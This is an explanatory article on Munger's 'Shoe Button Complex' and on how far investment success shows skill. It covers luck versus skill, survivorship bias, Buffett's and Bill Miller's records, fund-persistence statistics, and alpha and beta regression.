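# The Shoe Button Complex and how far success in investing shows expertise

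## What is the Shoe Button Complex?

The Shoe Button Complex is the habit of speaking as an authority on every subject because one has succeeded in business. The name comes from Charlie Munger (1924–2023), a lawyer turned investor who was vice chair of the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway from 1978 until his death. His partner, Warren Buffett, built Berkshire out of a failing New England textile maker he took control of in 1965, and died on 1 December 2026, aged 96. Croucher (2026), in *Warren Buffett and Michael Caine made common sense an art form*, credits Buffett with "a well-justified guru status in the financial markets". Few people would dispute that, but it is less clear how much weight his success gives his opinions on marriage, medicine or the future of the country. It is even less clear for a wealthy person with a much shorter investing record.

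The investors' joke raises a general question about evidence. How much can a listener learn about a speaker's judgement from knowing that the speaker got rich or has a winning record?

### The story and its sources

Munger's story is about a man who cornered the market in shoe buttons, the small fasteners once common on boots. This meant he controlled so much of the supply that everyone else had to buy at his price. He then held forth on everything. The joke depends on how little shoe buttons have to do with his other subjects, since someone could learn everything about them without learning anything about foreign policy.

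The story circulates second-hand. 25iq's *Charlie Munger*, a long alphabetical collection of Munger's sayings, mostly without sources, does not include it. The source closest to Buffett and Munger is *The Snowball* (Schroeder, 2008), a biography of Buffett by Alice Schroeder, a former Morgan Stanley analyst who had exclusive access to him for the book (Kellogg School, 2009). Schroeder writes that Buffett was always wary of the complex, which she explains, in her own words rather than Munger's, as "pontificating on any and all subjects merely because he was an expert on business".

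Despite this wariness, Schroeder writes, by the mid-1990s both men were getting and answering more and more questions about "the business of life". Buffett liked to compare a person's mind and body to a car when he spoke to students and athletes. In his story, a genie offers a sixteen-year-old any car he wants, on the condition that it is the last car he will ever own. The boy would therefore read the manual about five times, keep the car in a garage and fix every scratch before it could rust.

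This is probably not the Shoe Button Complex in any harmful form. The advice is outside Buffett's subject, and the students no doubt listened because he was rich, but the whole argument is in the fable, and anyone can check it without knowing who Buffett was. The trouble starts when listeners cannot check an opinion and accept it because the speaker is successful.

The complex can also affect a whole company and lose it money. Munger said the managers at GEICO, a car insurer in which Berkshire invested, had come to think that "because they were making a lot of money, they knew everything", and huge losses followed. According to him, they only had to cut out the folly and go back to the good insurance business they already had.

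### What Munger objected to

Munger advised people to learn from many fields, though the story could easily be read as advice to stick to one's trade. In a lecture to business students at the University of Southern California, which *The Best of Charlie Munger* (Bledsoe, 2012) reprints from a 1995 newsletter, he treated stock picking as a small branch of "worldly wisdom" and told the students to learn the main ideas of many disciplines, such as probability, accounting, psychology and engineering. He reckoned that 80 or 90 of these "models" provide about 90% of what a person needs to be worldly-wise, and warned that people who have only one or two will distort reality to fit them.

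So the fault is talking about one field merely because of success in another, and "merely" is the important word in Schroeder's explanation. The shoe-button man relies on his success in the button business whatever the subject. Someone who has studied psychology can move into that field without committing the fault, because they are relying on what they studied.

This test is awkward for Munger himself. In 25iq's collection of his remarks, which covers topics from academia to worry, he proposes removing three quarters of university faculty (everyone outside the hard sciences), recommends a single-payer health system with an opt-out, and says how he would tax income, capital gains and estates. He may have read widely on each of these subjects, but a listener could not tell that from his fortune, and his tone is much the same whether he is discussing candy shops or Social Security.

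Elsewhere in the same collection, Munger is far more careful. He says that neither he nor Buffett ever made money on big predictions about the economy, and that both were at a big disadvantage in understanding software and computer chips. They used the term "circle of competence" for the area in which a person has real skill, and they thought its size mattered much less than knowing where it ends. Munger said, "You don't really have a competency if you don't know the edge of it."

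That rule works well for a speaker but poorly for an audience. Munger also held that a competent person pretty much knows the limits of his competence, and the shoe-button man would have agreed. But someone who is wrong about those limits feels just as sure as someone who is right, so the audience needs evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's own judgment.

### Plato's craftsmen and Smith's rich men

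The complaint is much older than Munger. In Plato's *Apology*, Socrates tells the court at his trial in Athens in 399 BC how he questioned people with a reputation for wisdom, coming last to the craftsmen (22d–e). He found that they knew many fine things that he did not. But each craftsman also thought himself very wise about the greatest matters because he practised his craft well, and in Socrates' view this error outweighed their knowledge.

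Plato's version is simpler than Munger's in one way, because nobody doubts the craftsmen's skill: a bad shoemaker's shoes fall apart. Socrates disputes only the step from knowing a craft to judging everything else, which the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls epistemic trespassing. An investor's skill is itself open to doubt, since a person can get rich from a bad decision that happened to turn out well.

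Adam Smith gives a reason why people listen to the man with the buttons, which Plato's passage does not. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith describes a disposition to admire, and almost to worship, the rich and the powerful, and he complains that people give wealth the respect they owe to wisdom and virtue. He was writing about moral admiration and did not ask whether rich men's factual opinions are true, so he is only a partial ancestor of the idea. Munger loved Smith, according to the magazine Financial History (2024), though the admiration described there is for the invisible hand, Smith's account of how self-interest can serve the public good. Psychologists have since run experiments on the kind of deference to the rich that Smith described.

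### From success to skill, and from skill to other subjects

Trusting a successful person on a new subject takes two inferences, which people in conversation usually treat as one. The listener first infers from the person's success in one field that they are skilled in it, and then infers from that skill that they are reliable on the new subject.

Safal Niveshak's *The Shoe Button Complex*, an article on an Indian investing site, raises the question of how much weight to give the advice of an entrepreneur who has built a multi-million-dollar business. That success could be due to skill or luck, so the article adds that the entrepreneur has built several successful businesses, which makes pure luck less likely. It then repeats the question, but readers still can't answer it because they don't yet know what the advice is about.

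The inference from success to skill can hold while the inference from skill to a new subject fails, and vice versa. If a woman makes a fortune buying flats by studying rents, leases and transport plans, and repeats this in three cities, her success reflects real skill. But that skill gives no support to her claim that a new drug is safe, because knowledge of property has no bearing on a drug's side effects.

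In a second version of the story, she bought the flats without much thought, and a year later the city announced a railway station at the end of the street. This time someone asks her where to open a shop. Skill at picking flats would carry over rather well to picking shop premises, but she doesn't have that skill. She could still be right in either story, but the money she made is not a reason to believe her. If she had trained as a pharmacist before she went into property, her view of the drug in the first story would deserve attention because of that training.

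Real cases are harder to classify because outsiders seldom see how the decisions were made. Timothy Dexter, an eccentric New England merchant of the eighteenth century, sent coal to Newcastle, the centre of the English coal trade, and made a profit because the miners were on strike. He also shipped stray cats to the Caribbean, where people used them to fight a rat infestation. Amusing Planet's *Timothy Dexter's Curious Business Ventures* (2025) describes how such cargoes made him a folk hero, known for getting rich by doing everything wrong. It also quotes an early biographer, Samuel Knapp, who thought Dexter was no fool and credited his success to "most excellent judgment". The profits fit both accounts, since whether the coal shipment was clever or silly depends on whether Dexter knew about the strike.

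### Skill, luck and the whole record

*Skill* is the part of a person's results that one would expect to recur if the person repeated the same kind of task, and *luck* is the rest. Having Dexter send off fifty more cargoes would therefore settle the argument about him. Most successes involve both skill and luck. Munger said of his own that "some of our success we predicted and some of it was fortuitous", but he and Buffett took credit for all of it.

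A *track record* is all of a person's past decisions or forecasts of one kind, including the failures, with their outcomes. People rarely get to see one. Munger observed that when a company's acquisition goes badly, everybody soon forgets the presentations made in favor of it, and he praised Johnson & Johnson for making its managers go back and read theirs. Even a company that does this will miss the purchases it failed to make, because they don't appear in its accounts. Munger thought these were Berkshire's worst mistakes and had cost it billions.

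The number of decisions also affects how easily an outsider can separate skill from luck. Munger said that without its top fifteen decisions, Berkshire's record would be pretty average. He was praising the patience to wait for years and then bet heavily on a rare good chance. That may well be the right way to invest, but it leaves an outsider with only a few large successes to judge by, while someone judging a weather forecaster has thousands of forecasts.

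*Survivorship bias* is the error of counting only those who lasted or succeeded, when the rest have dropped out of view. Suppose that thirty men each tried to corner a different small market, such as hatpins or collar studs, and twenty-nine went broke. Only the thirtieth now has an audience for his opinions. He may have been shrewder than the others, but his listeners have never met the twenty-nine and cannot tell whether any of them was just as shrewd.

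### Some evidence, but how much?

Wealth is still some evidence of expertise, because making money in business usually takes some true beliefs about costs, customers or prices. Munger himself suggested, as a rough rule, that an organisation which is foolish in one way about a complex system is all too likely to be foolish in another. If he meant more likely than average, then organisations that avoid the first kind of foolishness must be less likely than average to show the second, because the two groups together make up the average. Competence in one area is then at least weak evidence of competence in another.

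How faint the evidence is depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, 100 of 5,000 investors have real skill. One in ten of the skilled investors gets rich, as does one in a hundred of the others. The likelihood ratio of a fortune, as evidence of skill, is therefore 10% divided by 1%, or 10. There are 10 rich investors with skill and 49 without, so a rich investor picked at random has about a 17% chance of being skilled. That is much higher than the 2% chance for investors in general, but still low.

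Wealth is even weaker evidence of good judgment on another subject than it is of investing skill. Suppose skilled investors are right about some yes-or-no question of public policy 60% of the time, and everyone else 50%. The rich group will then be right 51.7% of the time, against 50.2% for all 5,000, a difference of about one and a half percentage points. If every rich investor were skilled, the rich group would be right 60% of the time. This calculation is too simple because it assumes that wealth is related to being right about the policy question only through investing skill. Rich people may also have better-informed friends, which could make them more likely to be right, or a stake in the answer, which could make them less likely to be.

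The result depends heavily on one of the invented numbers, the share of unskilled investors who get rich anyway. If that share is one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, the likelihood ratio rises to 100 and about two in three rich investors are skilled.

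## How many outstanding records would luck alone produce?

In the example of the 5,000 investors, the conclusion depended almost entirely on how many people get rich without skill. Nobody can observe that number directly, but we can estimate it for fund managers by calculating how many would have outstanding records if none of them had any skill.

If 10,000 managers each have a 50% chance of beating the market in any year, regardless of their past results, about 5,000 will beat it in the first year and about 2,500 will beat it two years running. After ten years, the expected number of perfect records is 10,000 × (1/2)^10, or roughly ten. Those ten managers would probably be famous, and nothing in their results could contradict their explanations for their success.

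### Adding some skill

Now suppose 100 of the 10,000 managers are skilled and have a 60% chance of beating the market each year. The chance that a skilled manager beats it ten years in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the skilled group produces about 0.6 perfect records. The other 9,900 managers produce about 9.7. A manager with a perfect record therefore has only about a 6% chance of being skilled.

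One winning year is 1.2 times as probable for a skilled manager as for an unskilled one (60% against 50%), so ten winning years are 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as probable. With this likelihood ratio, the record is evidence of skill, but it raises the chance of skill only from 1% to 6% because unskilled managers outnumbered skilled ones by 99 to 1 at the start.

The result depends on both invented numbers. If 1,000 of the managers were skilled instead of 100, about 41% of perfect records would belong to skilled managers. If there were still only 100, but each had a 70% chance of winning each year, about 23% would. So two people can reasonably disagree about whether the same ten-year record shows skill if they disagree about how common skill is or how much difference it makes.

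Most skilled managers would not have a perfect record. A typical decade for one of them is six wins and four losses. Each losing year counts against skill, because its probability is 40% for a skilled manager and 50% under luck alone, a ratio of 0.8. The whole decade therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, and it would take some 230 years of typical results to bring the odds of skill up to even. *The Triumph of the Random* (Mlodinow, 2009) gives a similar example from baseball. If one team has a 55% chance of winning each game, the weaker team still wins a best-of-seven series 40% of the time, and the series would have to be the best of 269 games to cut that to 5%. However, counting wins ignores their size, so an investor who wins by huge margins can show skill in fewer years.

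The same numbers show *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones when luck played a part. The managers with ten straight wins are mostly lucky, so on average they have a 50.6% chance of winning in the eleventh year, compared with 50.1% for all 10,000 managers. About half of them are likely to lose that year without having become lazy or arrogant, because as a group they were never much better than the rest.

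### Buffett's orangutans

Warren Buffett told the best-known version of this story in a 1984 article published by Columbia Business School. He imagined 225 million Americans each betting a dollar on a daily coin flip, with the losers dropping out and the winners staking everything again. After 20 days, 215 people would have called every flip correctly and each turned a dollar into over a million. They would write books about their method and attend seminars on coin-flipping around the country. A professor would point out that 225 million orangutans would have done just as well.

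But Buffett told the story to argue against it. If 40 of the 215 winning orangutans came from one zoo in Omaha, he said, anyone would want to know what the zookeeper was feeding them. He then presented nine investment records from what he called the "intellectual village" of Graham-and-Doddsville. Benjamin Graham and David Dodd taught investing at Columbia, and their followers looked for shares that sold for much less than the underlying business was worth. Walter Schloss, one of these followers, earned 21.3% a year over 28 years before deducting his share of the profits, while the index earned 8.4%. Charlie Munger's partnership earned 19.8% a year from 1962 to 1975 before deducting his share, while the Dow earned 5.0%.

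This argument is good in principle, and Buffett set out two conditions for it. The investors must not have been picked from thousands after they had won, and they must have chosen their shares independently, since a hundred people who copy one lucky caller count as only one case. He said he had identified all the investors years earlier and that they owned very different shares.

The evidence that Buffett picked his winners in advance is strongest for his old colleagues. He was one of four junior employees at Graham's firm in the mid-1950s. He could trace the records of three of the four, including his own, and all three were excellent. He also recommended one manager, Bill Ruane, to his own investors when he closed his partnership, and Ruane's Sequoia Fund went on to earn 17.2% a year against 10.0% for the index. Sequoia trailed the index in each of its first four calendar years, counting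 the part-year in which it opened, so an investor who judged by streaks would have left before it did well. For the others, readers have to take Buffett's word about when he spotted them. He also didn't say how many people had taken Graham's or Dodd's classes, tried the method and done badly. Without that number, nobody can work out how unusual the village was.

The records' independence is more doubtful. People who own different shares can still win and lose together if the shares are all of one type, such as cheap, neglected companies. Buffett's own tables show some sign of this. Six of the investment partnerships and funds were running in 1973, when the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, fell by 14.8%. Four of the six lost between 24% and 42%. Those losses also cast doubt on his claim that the group took far less risk than average. The nine records probably amount to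 fewer than nine independent pieces of evidence, though it's hard to say how many fewer.

Even so, luck is a weak explanation for results this good over so long. Schloss beat the index in 22 of 28 full years, which a coin-flipper would manage about once in 540 attempts. That is striking if he was one of four people in a small office, but not if someone found him by searching 10,000 records, because about 19 in 10,000 coin-flippers would do as well. The size of his lead over the index is much harder to attribute to luck than the number of years he beat it.

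Skeffington, the winner of a 2015 writing competition for young statisticians, applied the win-counting test to Buffett. Berkshire's book value per share (its assets minus its debts, divided by the number of shares) grew faster than the S&P 500 in 39 of 49 years. Skeffington compared this with 500 coin-flipping orangutans, one for each company in the index, and concluded that Buffett was better than the luckiest of them. The expected number of orangutans with 39 or more wins is only about 0.01. But this result depends heavily on the size of the group. Among a million investors, about 19 would match that record by luck, and Skeffington admits that counting all of Buffett's competitors is practically impossible.

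In *Luck versus Skill*, the finance professors Cochrane and Moskowitz concede that the usual academic answer about Buffett, that maybe he just got lucky, "is not satisfying". They also ask how anyone could tell afterwards whether a single investor was skilled or lucky. Buffett's results make skill much more likely, but a coin-flipping test can't settle whether he was skilled, because people chose him as the example after he had won.

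### Bill Miller's fifteen years

Bill Miller has the best-known streak in fund management. His fund, Legg Mason Value Trust, beat the S&P 500 in every calendar year from 1991 to 2005. According to Zweig's *The Long Climb and Steep Descent of Legg Mason's Top Stock Picker*, $10,000 invested in the fund at the start of the streak grew to $98,079 by the end, compared with $51,354 for the index.

Shortly before the fifteenth win, La Monica (2005), in *Man vs. Market*, put the odds that the streak was mere luck at less than one in 372,000, and wrote that one more win would make them one in 931,000. Both figures come from giving a manager a 40% chance of winning each year. They are the odds that one particular manager, chosen in 1991 before the streak began, would win every year by luck, which differ from the odds that luck explains the streak once it has happened. In the example with 100 skilled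 managers, an unskilled manager has about a one in 1,000 chance of ten straight wins, yet 94% of the managers who achieve it are unskilled.

Nobody singled out Miller in 1991. People noticed him because he kept winning, and they would have noticed any other manager who did the same. Mlodinow therefore calculated the chance that at least one manager would match or exceed Miller's streak if all comparable fund managers over 40 years had been flipping coins. It was 75%, because there were a great many managers and the 15 years could have started at any time.

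Mlodinow's coin toss gives managers rather generous odds, because most funds lose to the index in most years. In *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026*, Ganti, Flaherty and Didio (2026) report that 79% of large-company funds trailed the S&P 500 in 2025 and 67% did in the first half of 2026. Suppose there are just enough managers to produce Mlodinow's 75% chance that someone matches Miller's streak when the yearly odds are even. If each manager instead has La Monica's 40% chance of beating the index in a given year, the probability of a match drops to roughly 5%. A ten-point change in an assumption that nobody can check very well therefore makes a streak like Miller's fairly surprising instead of quite likely.

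In a letter that Institutional Investor reported, Miller called the streak "a fortunate accident of the calendar", because December to December was the only twelve-month period over which his fund had always beaten the index. There would have been no streak if people had measured years from June to June.

Miller's fund lost 55% in 2008, and over the five years after the streak it lost 9% a year and came last of the 840 funds in its category, according to FT Alphaville's *Randomness & The Lesson Of Bill Miller* (2011). If Miller had only been lucky, one would expect ordinary results afterwards rather than last place, although Mlodinow thought the early part of the slump was consistent with luck alone. A better explanation is that Miller made large, unusual bets throughout. He liked to buy more of a share as it fell, which worked very well with technology companies and failed with banks in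 the financial crisis.

Over his whole time in charge, Miller gained 9.39% a year after annual costs of nearly 1.8%, against 9.14% for the index. That is a respectable record and would probably support some claim to skill before costs, but it would not have made him famous. Christopher Davis, a friend and competitor, told Zweig that people would be lionizing Miller if the same results had come in the opposite order.

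Some evidence suggests that streaks in general are more common than they would be by luck alone. LeCompte summarises a 2010 paper by Andrew Mauboussin and Samuel Arbesman, who compared the records of 5,593 funds from 1962 to 2008 with 10,000 simulations in which no manager had skill. The real funds had 454 winning streaks of five years or more, more than the simulations predicted. Skill could explain the excess, but so could an investing style that stays in favour for several years and raises the returns of many funds.

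### The funds that disappear

All these counts assume that somebody kept a list of everyone who started, but often nobody did. When a fund does badly, the company that runs it may close it or merge it into a more successful one, and anyone who later looks up the funds on sale won't find it.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, the company that runs the S&P 500, uses a database that still includes funds after they close or merge. The latest edition of its yearly *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, sorts funds into four equal groups by their returns from 2015 to 2020 and gives the percentage of each group that had closed or merged by the end of 2025.

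| Rank in 2015–2020 | All US share funds | Large-company funds | Small-company funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 9.8% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| Second quarter | 12.5% | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Third quarter | 11.6% | 11.3% | 15.0% |
| Bottom quarter | 23.1% | 16.4% | 24.8% |

The worst funds were more than twice as likely to disappear as the best. Over a single five-year period, this causes only a modest distortion. Without the closed and merged funds, those that started in the bottom quarter make up about 22.5% of the remaining funds instead of 25%. But funds disappear in every period, so the distortion grows over a career.

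Companies also drop out of share indices. Ranse (2025), in *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices*, reconstructed the past membership of an Indian small-company index. The companies in the index in 2025 had returned 26.2% a year since 2016, while all 1,437 that had belonged to it at some point returned 21.2%. An investor who tested a strategy only on the current members would have overstated its return by five percentage points a year, because the test left out companies that had since dropped out. Ranse had to estimate the old membership from trading data, so the exact gap is uncertain.

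Other failures never reach the record. A fund company can give several new funds a little of its own money, wait a few years, and open to the public only those that did well. The economists Fama and French call the resulting error *incubation bias*. If a company starts eight funds that do no better than coin flips, then on average one of them will have beaten the market every year for three years, and the company can truthfully advertise that fund's record.

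Skeffington describes a fraud that works the same way. A stranger writes to many football fans, telling half of them that one team will win and the other half that its opponent will. He repeats this each week, writing only to the fans whose previous letter was right. If he starts with 1,024 people, after ten weeks one of them has received ten correct predictions in a row. That person cannot tell from his own letters how many others were sent.

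### Do this year's winners win again?

One way to look for skill without relying on a famous name is to measure *persistence*, how far investors who did well in one period also do well in the next. Ganti and colleagues counted how many funds in the top half of their category in one year stayed there every year afterwards. By luck alone, 25% would stay for two more years and 6.25% for four more.

| Type of fund | Top half in 2023, still there in 2024 and 2025 | Top half in 2021, still there every year to 2025 |
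|---|---|---|
| All US share funds | 49.4% | 7.9% |
| Large companies | 49.4% | 4.5% |
| Medium-sized companies | 32.3% | 8.2% |
| Small companies | 32.9% | 9.8% |
| Companies of all sizes | 43.9% | 6.6% |
| Expected by luck | 25% | 6.25% |

Ganti and colleagues lead with the 4.5%, and treat it as evidence that success tends to come from luck rather than skill. S&P has an interest in that conclusion because it earns money by licensing its indices, and the funds that track an index compete with funds run by stock pickers. The figure is correct, but it's the only one in the table that is lower than luck would produce. It means 15 funds out of 334, when luck would leave about 21, and a shortfall of six could easily be chance. Over three years, large-company funds stayed in the top half at twice the rate that luck would produce.

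The stricter test, staying in the top quarter, has the same problem. None of the 164 large-company funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there through 2025, but luck alone would leave only 0.6 of a fund, so this is not strong evidence against skill. Over the shorter period, 29% of the top-quarter funds from 2023 were still there in 2025, compared with about 6% expected from luck. The equivalent figure a year earlier was zero.

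The swings in fund rankings are too large for coin flips, and they probably come from changes in which types of shares are doing well. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2021, 59% were still there a year later. By luck alone, half of those, or about 29% of the original group, would have remained there in 2023, but only 7% did. Of the large-company funds in the bottom quarter for 2019–2022, 49% moved to the top quarter for 2022–2025, while only 6% of those in the top quarter stayed there. S&P doesn't explain this reversal. But if a manager sticks to one type of share, the fund will do well when that type rises and badly when it falls, even if the manager's ability doesn't change. Three years of results, good or bad, are therefore poor evidence of how skilled a manager is.

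S&P also compares two separate five-year periods and finds that well under half of the winners in the first period won again in the second, partly because it counts funds that closed or changed style as failures to repeat. Of the top-half large-company funds, 40% repeated, 35% fell into the bottom half, and 25% closed or changed style. Among the funds that stayed open and kept their style, 53% repeated, slightly more than the 50% expected from chance.

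### Comparing the whole industry with luck

Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, thought persistence tests were weak because a year or so of results is mostly noise, so they used each fund's whole history. They measured the alpha of each of 3,156 American funds between 1984 and 2006. Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the market and other known sources of return would have provided.

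They then simulated 10,000 histories in which no manager had skill. To do this, they subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns, so that its true alpha was zero, and drew months at random. In each history, some funds did very well by luck. If the best real funds did better than the best simulated ones, some of their managers must have been skilled.

Fama and French found little sign of this after costs. They scored each fund by its alpha relative to the uncertainty in measuring it. The fund at the 95th percentile scored 1.54, compared with 1.68 in the average simulation. The top 1% or so of funds matched the simulations, which suggests that a few managers had enough skill to cover their costs, but most funds did worse than they would have if every manager had that much skill.

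Results were better before costs, when the same fund scored 2.04 against the 1.68 expected from luck. There were also more very bad funds than luck would produce. So managers differed in skill, but not by much. Fama and French estimated that only about 16% of funds could beat comparable investments by more than 1.25 percentage points a year, and about 2% by more than 2.5 points. An investor paying a fee of one point a year would keep little of the extra return, even with one of the better managers.

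Later work suggests that Fama and French's test was too hard to pass. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, Harvey and Liu (2022) planted funds with known skill in simulated data and found that the test often missed them. The problem was funds with short histories. A random draw could leave such a fund with even fewer months than it really had, and a score based on a handful of months can be extremely high, which made luck look more powerful than it is. Harvey and Liu also showed that a 2006 method by Robert Kosowski and others, which had found many skilled managers, found them even when there were none. With the method repaired, the evidence for skill fell somewhere between the two earlier results.

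The results for British funds are similar. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) applied both of the older methods to UK share funds and found with each that the average manager did not beat the benchmark after fees.

An investor can know that some managers are skilled without knowing which ones. Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill and a statistical test wrongly passes 5% of them, or about 50. If 80 funds pass altogether, about 30 are probably skilled, but the investor can't tell which 30 from the list.

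### Why the very best may not be the most skilled

The person at the very top of a ranking is still a better bet than the person a little further down if everyone takes similar risks, but can be a much worse bet if they don't.

Suppose 1,000 careful, skilled managers each gain between 8% and 14% in a year and could repeat the result. Another 1,000 have no skill and stake everything on a long shot. One in ten of these gamblers doubles the money, and the rest lose a fifth of it. The 100 winning gamblers top that year's ranking, but they can expect to lose 8% on average if they make the same bet again. The skilled managers take places 101 to 1,100, so an investor who chose only from the top 100 would miss all of them.

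Real rankings are less tidy than this example, and a brilliant investor might also take large risks. But the example shows why an extreme result can be a worse sign of skill than a merely good one. In *The fair reward problem*, Sornette, Wheatley and Cauwels (2019) argue that rewarding results alone encourages a culture of gambling, especially where bailouts protect the losers.

Sornette and his co-authors also give a reason not to dismiss extreme success. The physicist William Shockley found that some researchers were a hundred times as productive as others, and suggested that small advantages multiply. If a task has ten steps and the result depends on their product, someone who is 50% better at each step will produce about 58 times as much. Modest differences in ability can therefore produce a huge gap in results without luck. Whether this applies depends on the work, because Shockley's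 researchers each produced many papers, which gave luck a chance to even out, while a gambler can succeed with a single win.

### What success stories can still teach

Buffett and Munger read stories about successful investors and businesses all their lives and urged other people to do the same, although such stories leave out the failures. Commoncog's *Stop Worrying About Survivorship Bias With This One Weird Trick* argues that they were right, provided that readers treat each story as an example of a concept and not as a recipe.

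Commoncog, a site that teaches business through case studies, draws on the psychologist Rand Spiro's research into doctors. Heart attacks can look very different from one patient to the next, so experienced doctors compare a new patient with pieces of many old cases. They read case reports to learn what forms something can take, rather than how often it happens.

Munger used the example of downtown department stores, which once seemed invincible because they stood where the streetcar lines crossed. Then people bought cars and moved to the suburbs, and shopping centres took over. A reader can learn from this how a business may depend on something outside its control, even without a full list of the department stores that survived. But to conclude that buying shops on street corners is the way to get rich, the reader would also need to know how many such shops failed.

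This is a sensible defence of reading business history. It doesn't help much with judging the people in the stories, because a case can show that a method once worked but not how often it fails. Commoncog also begins by arguing that such accomplished people must have thought of survivorship bias and found a way round it. They may well have, but assuming so means trusting them because they succeeded.

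## How much of an investor's gain came from the market?

The coin-flipping examples compared every manager with the market, so a rising market could not make anyone look clever. People seldom make that comparison when they talk about their own investments. Someone who has made 16% a year for ten years will usually mention the 16% but not what an index fund earned over the same decade.

The omission matters because almost everyone who owns shares gains when the market rises. O'Reilly's *Jerry Tsai*, a chapter of the book *Big Mistakes*, quotes the writer Humphrey Neill's advice, "Don't confuse brains with a bull market," and reports that the Dow has gained 10% or more in 47% of years since 1900.

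### Borrowing and concentration

Suppose the market returns 12% a year and an investor can borrow at 4%. For every $100 of her own, she borrows $50 and puts all $150 into an index fund. The fund earns $18, the interest costs $2, and she keeps $16, a return of 16% on her own money. If she resets the loan to half of her own money each year, she multiplies her money 4.4 times in ten years. Holding the same fund without borrowing would multiply her money 3.1 times.

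She has beaten the index ten years in a row without picking a single share. Counting her wins would make her look like one of the rare managers with a perfect record, but she needed only a good decade in the market, not skill or much luck. In a year when the market fell 30%, she would lose 47%.

Concentration, by contrast, widens the differences between investors' results. If 1,024 people each put everything into a different share, and each share either gains 52% or loses 28% in a year with equal odds, the average gain is again 12%. After ten years the expected result is still 3.1 times the original money, but the typical person, with five good years and five bad ones, has only 1.6 times. About 56 people have had at least eight good years, and each of them has at least 14.7 times the original money.

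The market also affects how much investors gain from luck. If shares had gained nothing on average, rising or falling 40% each year with equal odds, eight good years out of ten would have multiplied an investor's money only 5.3 times. With the same luck in a strong market, the investor would have made nearly three times as much.

### Separating alpha from beta

Economists separate these effects with a regression, which fits a line to the investor's past returns. For each month, it takes this form:

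r − f = α + β(m − f) + ε

Here r is the investor's return, m is the market's return, and f is the return on a safe asset such as short-term government debt. *Beta* (β) measures exposure to the market. With a beta of 1.5, the investor's return above the safe rate tends to move 1.5 points for each point the market moves. *Alpha* (α) is again the average return left over, but here after removing only the part due to the market. The residual, ε, is the part of each month's result that neither alpha nor the market explains.

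The woman with the loan earned 12 points more than the safe rate of 4%, while the market earned 8 points more. Her beta is 1.5, so the market accounts for all 12 of her points (1.5 × 8) and her alpha is zero. A more cautious man kept half his money in cash and earned 10% with a beta of 0.5. The market accounts for only 4 of his 6 points above the safe rate, which leaves an alpha of 2%. Although he earned less than the market, his record is the only one of the two that shows any sign of stock-picking skill.

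Even his alpha might be luck, because a few good residuals can raise the average. The usual test divides alpha by its likely error:

t = (alpha / residual volatility) × √years

*Residual volatility* is the typical size of a year's residual, measured by its standard deviation. The square root appears because good and bad years partly cancel out, so the error in a 16-year average is a quarter of the error in a single year. Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues (2019) derive this relationship in *Testing Sharpe ratio* for returns that are independent from period to period and follow a bell curve. By convention, researchers start to take an alpha seriously when t reaches about 2. An unskilled manager would reach that level by chance about once in 44 attempts.

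An alpha of 3% a year would be very valuable to a client. If residual volatility is 15%, the ratio of alpha to residual volatility is 0.2. The t-statistic is this ratio times the square root of the number of years, so it takes 100 years to reach 2. A manager with an excellent ratio of 0.5 would need 16 years.

Those figures are optimistic. A manager with a true ratio of 0.2 has only an even chance of scoring 2 or more after a century, because luck is as likely to lower the result as to raise it. He would need about 200 years for a four-in-five chance. The figures also assume that each year's residual is independent of the last, but an investing style can stay in or out of favour for years. If a fifth of each year's residual carried over into the next, the 16 years would become about 24.

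An investor who borrows to double her stake doubles both her alpha and her residual volatility, so the t-statistic of her alpha stays the same. She may get rich much faster, but a listener still needs as many years of returns to judge whether she has skill.

A low t is therefore poor evidence that a manager has no skill. In *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019) used simulated funds to test a standard method for separating skill from luck. The method underestimated how many funds had an alpha other than zero. Most professional investors will finish their careers before anyone can tell whether they had skill.

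### Buffett's alpha

Warren Buffett's record is an exception because it is very good and very long. In *Buffett's Alpha* (2018), Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen found that from October 1976 to March 2017, Berkshire Hathaway's shares returned an average of 18.6% a year above the rate on US Treasury bills, compared with 7.5% for the market. Berkshire's beta was only 0.69, so market exposure accounts for about 5 points of its return, and the remaining 13.4 points are alpha.

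Berkshire's residual volatility was 21.1%, which gives a ratio of 0.64. Over 40.5 years the formula gives a t of about 4.1, close to the 4.01 that Frazzini and colleagues report. An unskilled manager would get a t that high by luck about once in 30,000 attempts. The database Frazzini and colleagues used has 4,585 share funds, so luck alone would probably not produce a t as high as Buffett's in any of them.

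Frazzini and colleagues also ranked Berkshire by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is the return above the safe rate divided by volatility. Berkshire came 137th among all the funds, but first among the 186 with at least 40 years of history. The highest ratios often belonged to funds that did well but existed for only a short time.

Buffett also invested with borrowed money. Frazzini and colleagues estimate that Berkshire held about $1.70 of assets for each dollar of shareholders' money. Much of the other 70 cents came from its insurance companies, whose customers pay premiums up front and make claims later. This money cost Berkshire an average of 1.72% a year, about three points less than the US government paid on its short-term debt. But borrowing doesn't explain all of Berkshire's record. An investor who borrowed enough to hold $1.70 of the market for each dollar of their own would have earned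 about 12.7% a year above the safe rate, nearly six points less than Berkshire, and with more risk.

Researchers have found that some types of share have done better than the market over long periods, and they call these patterns *factors*. Frazzini and colleagues then added factors to the regression, so that Buffett would get no credit for owning a type of share that did well in general. The table shows the alpha that remained at each step, with t in brackets.

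| Sources of return taken out | Berkshire as a whole | Its listed shares |
|---|---|---|
| The market | 13.4% (4.01) | 5.8% (3.09) |
| Also company size, cheapness and recent price trend | 11.0% (3.30) | 4.5% (2.46) |
| Also safe, low-beta shares | 8.5% (2.55) | 3.0% (1.62) |
| Also high-quality companies | 5.4% (1.55) | 0.3% (0.16) |

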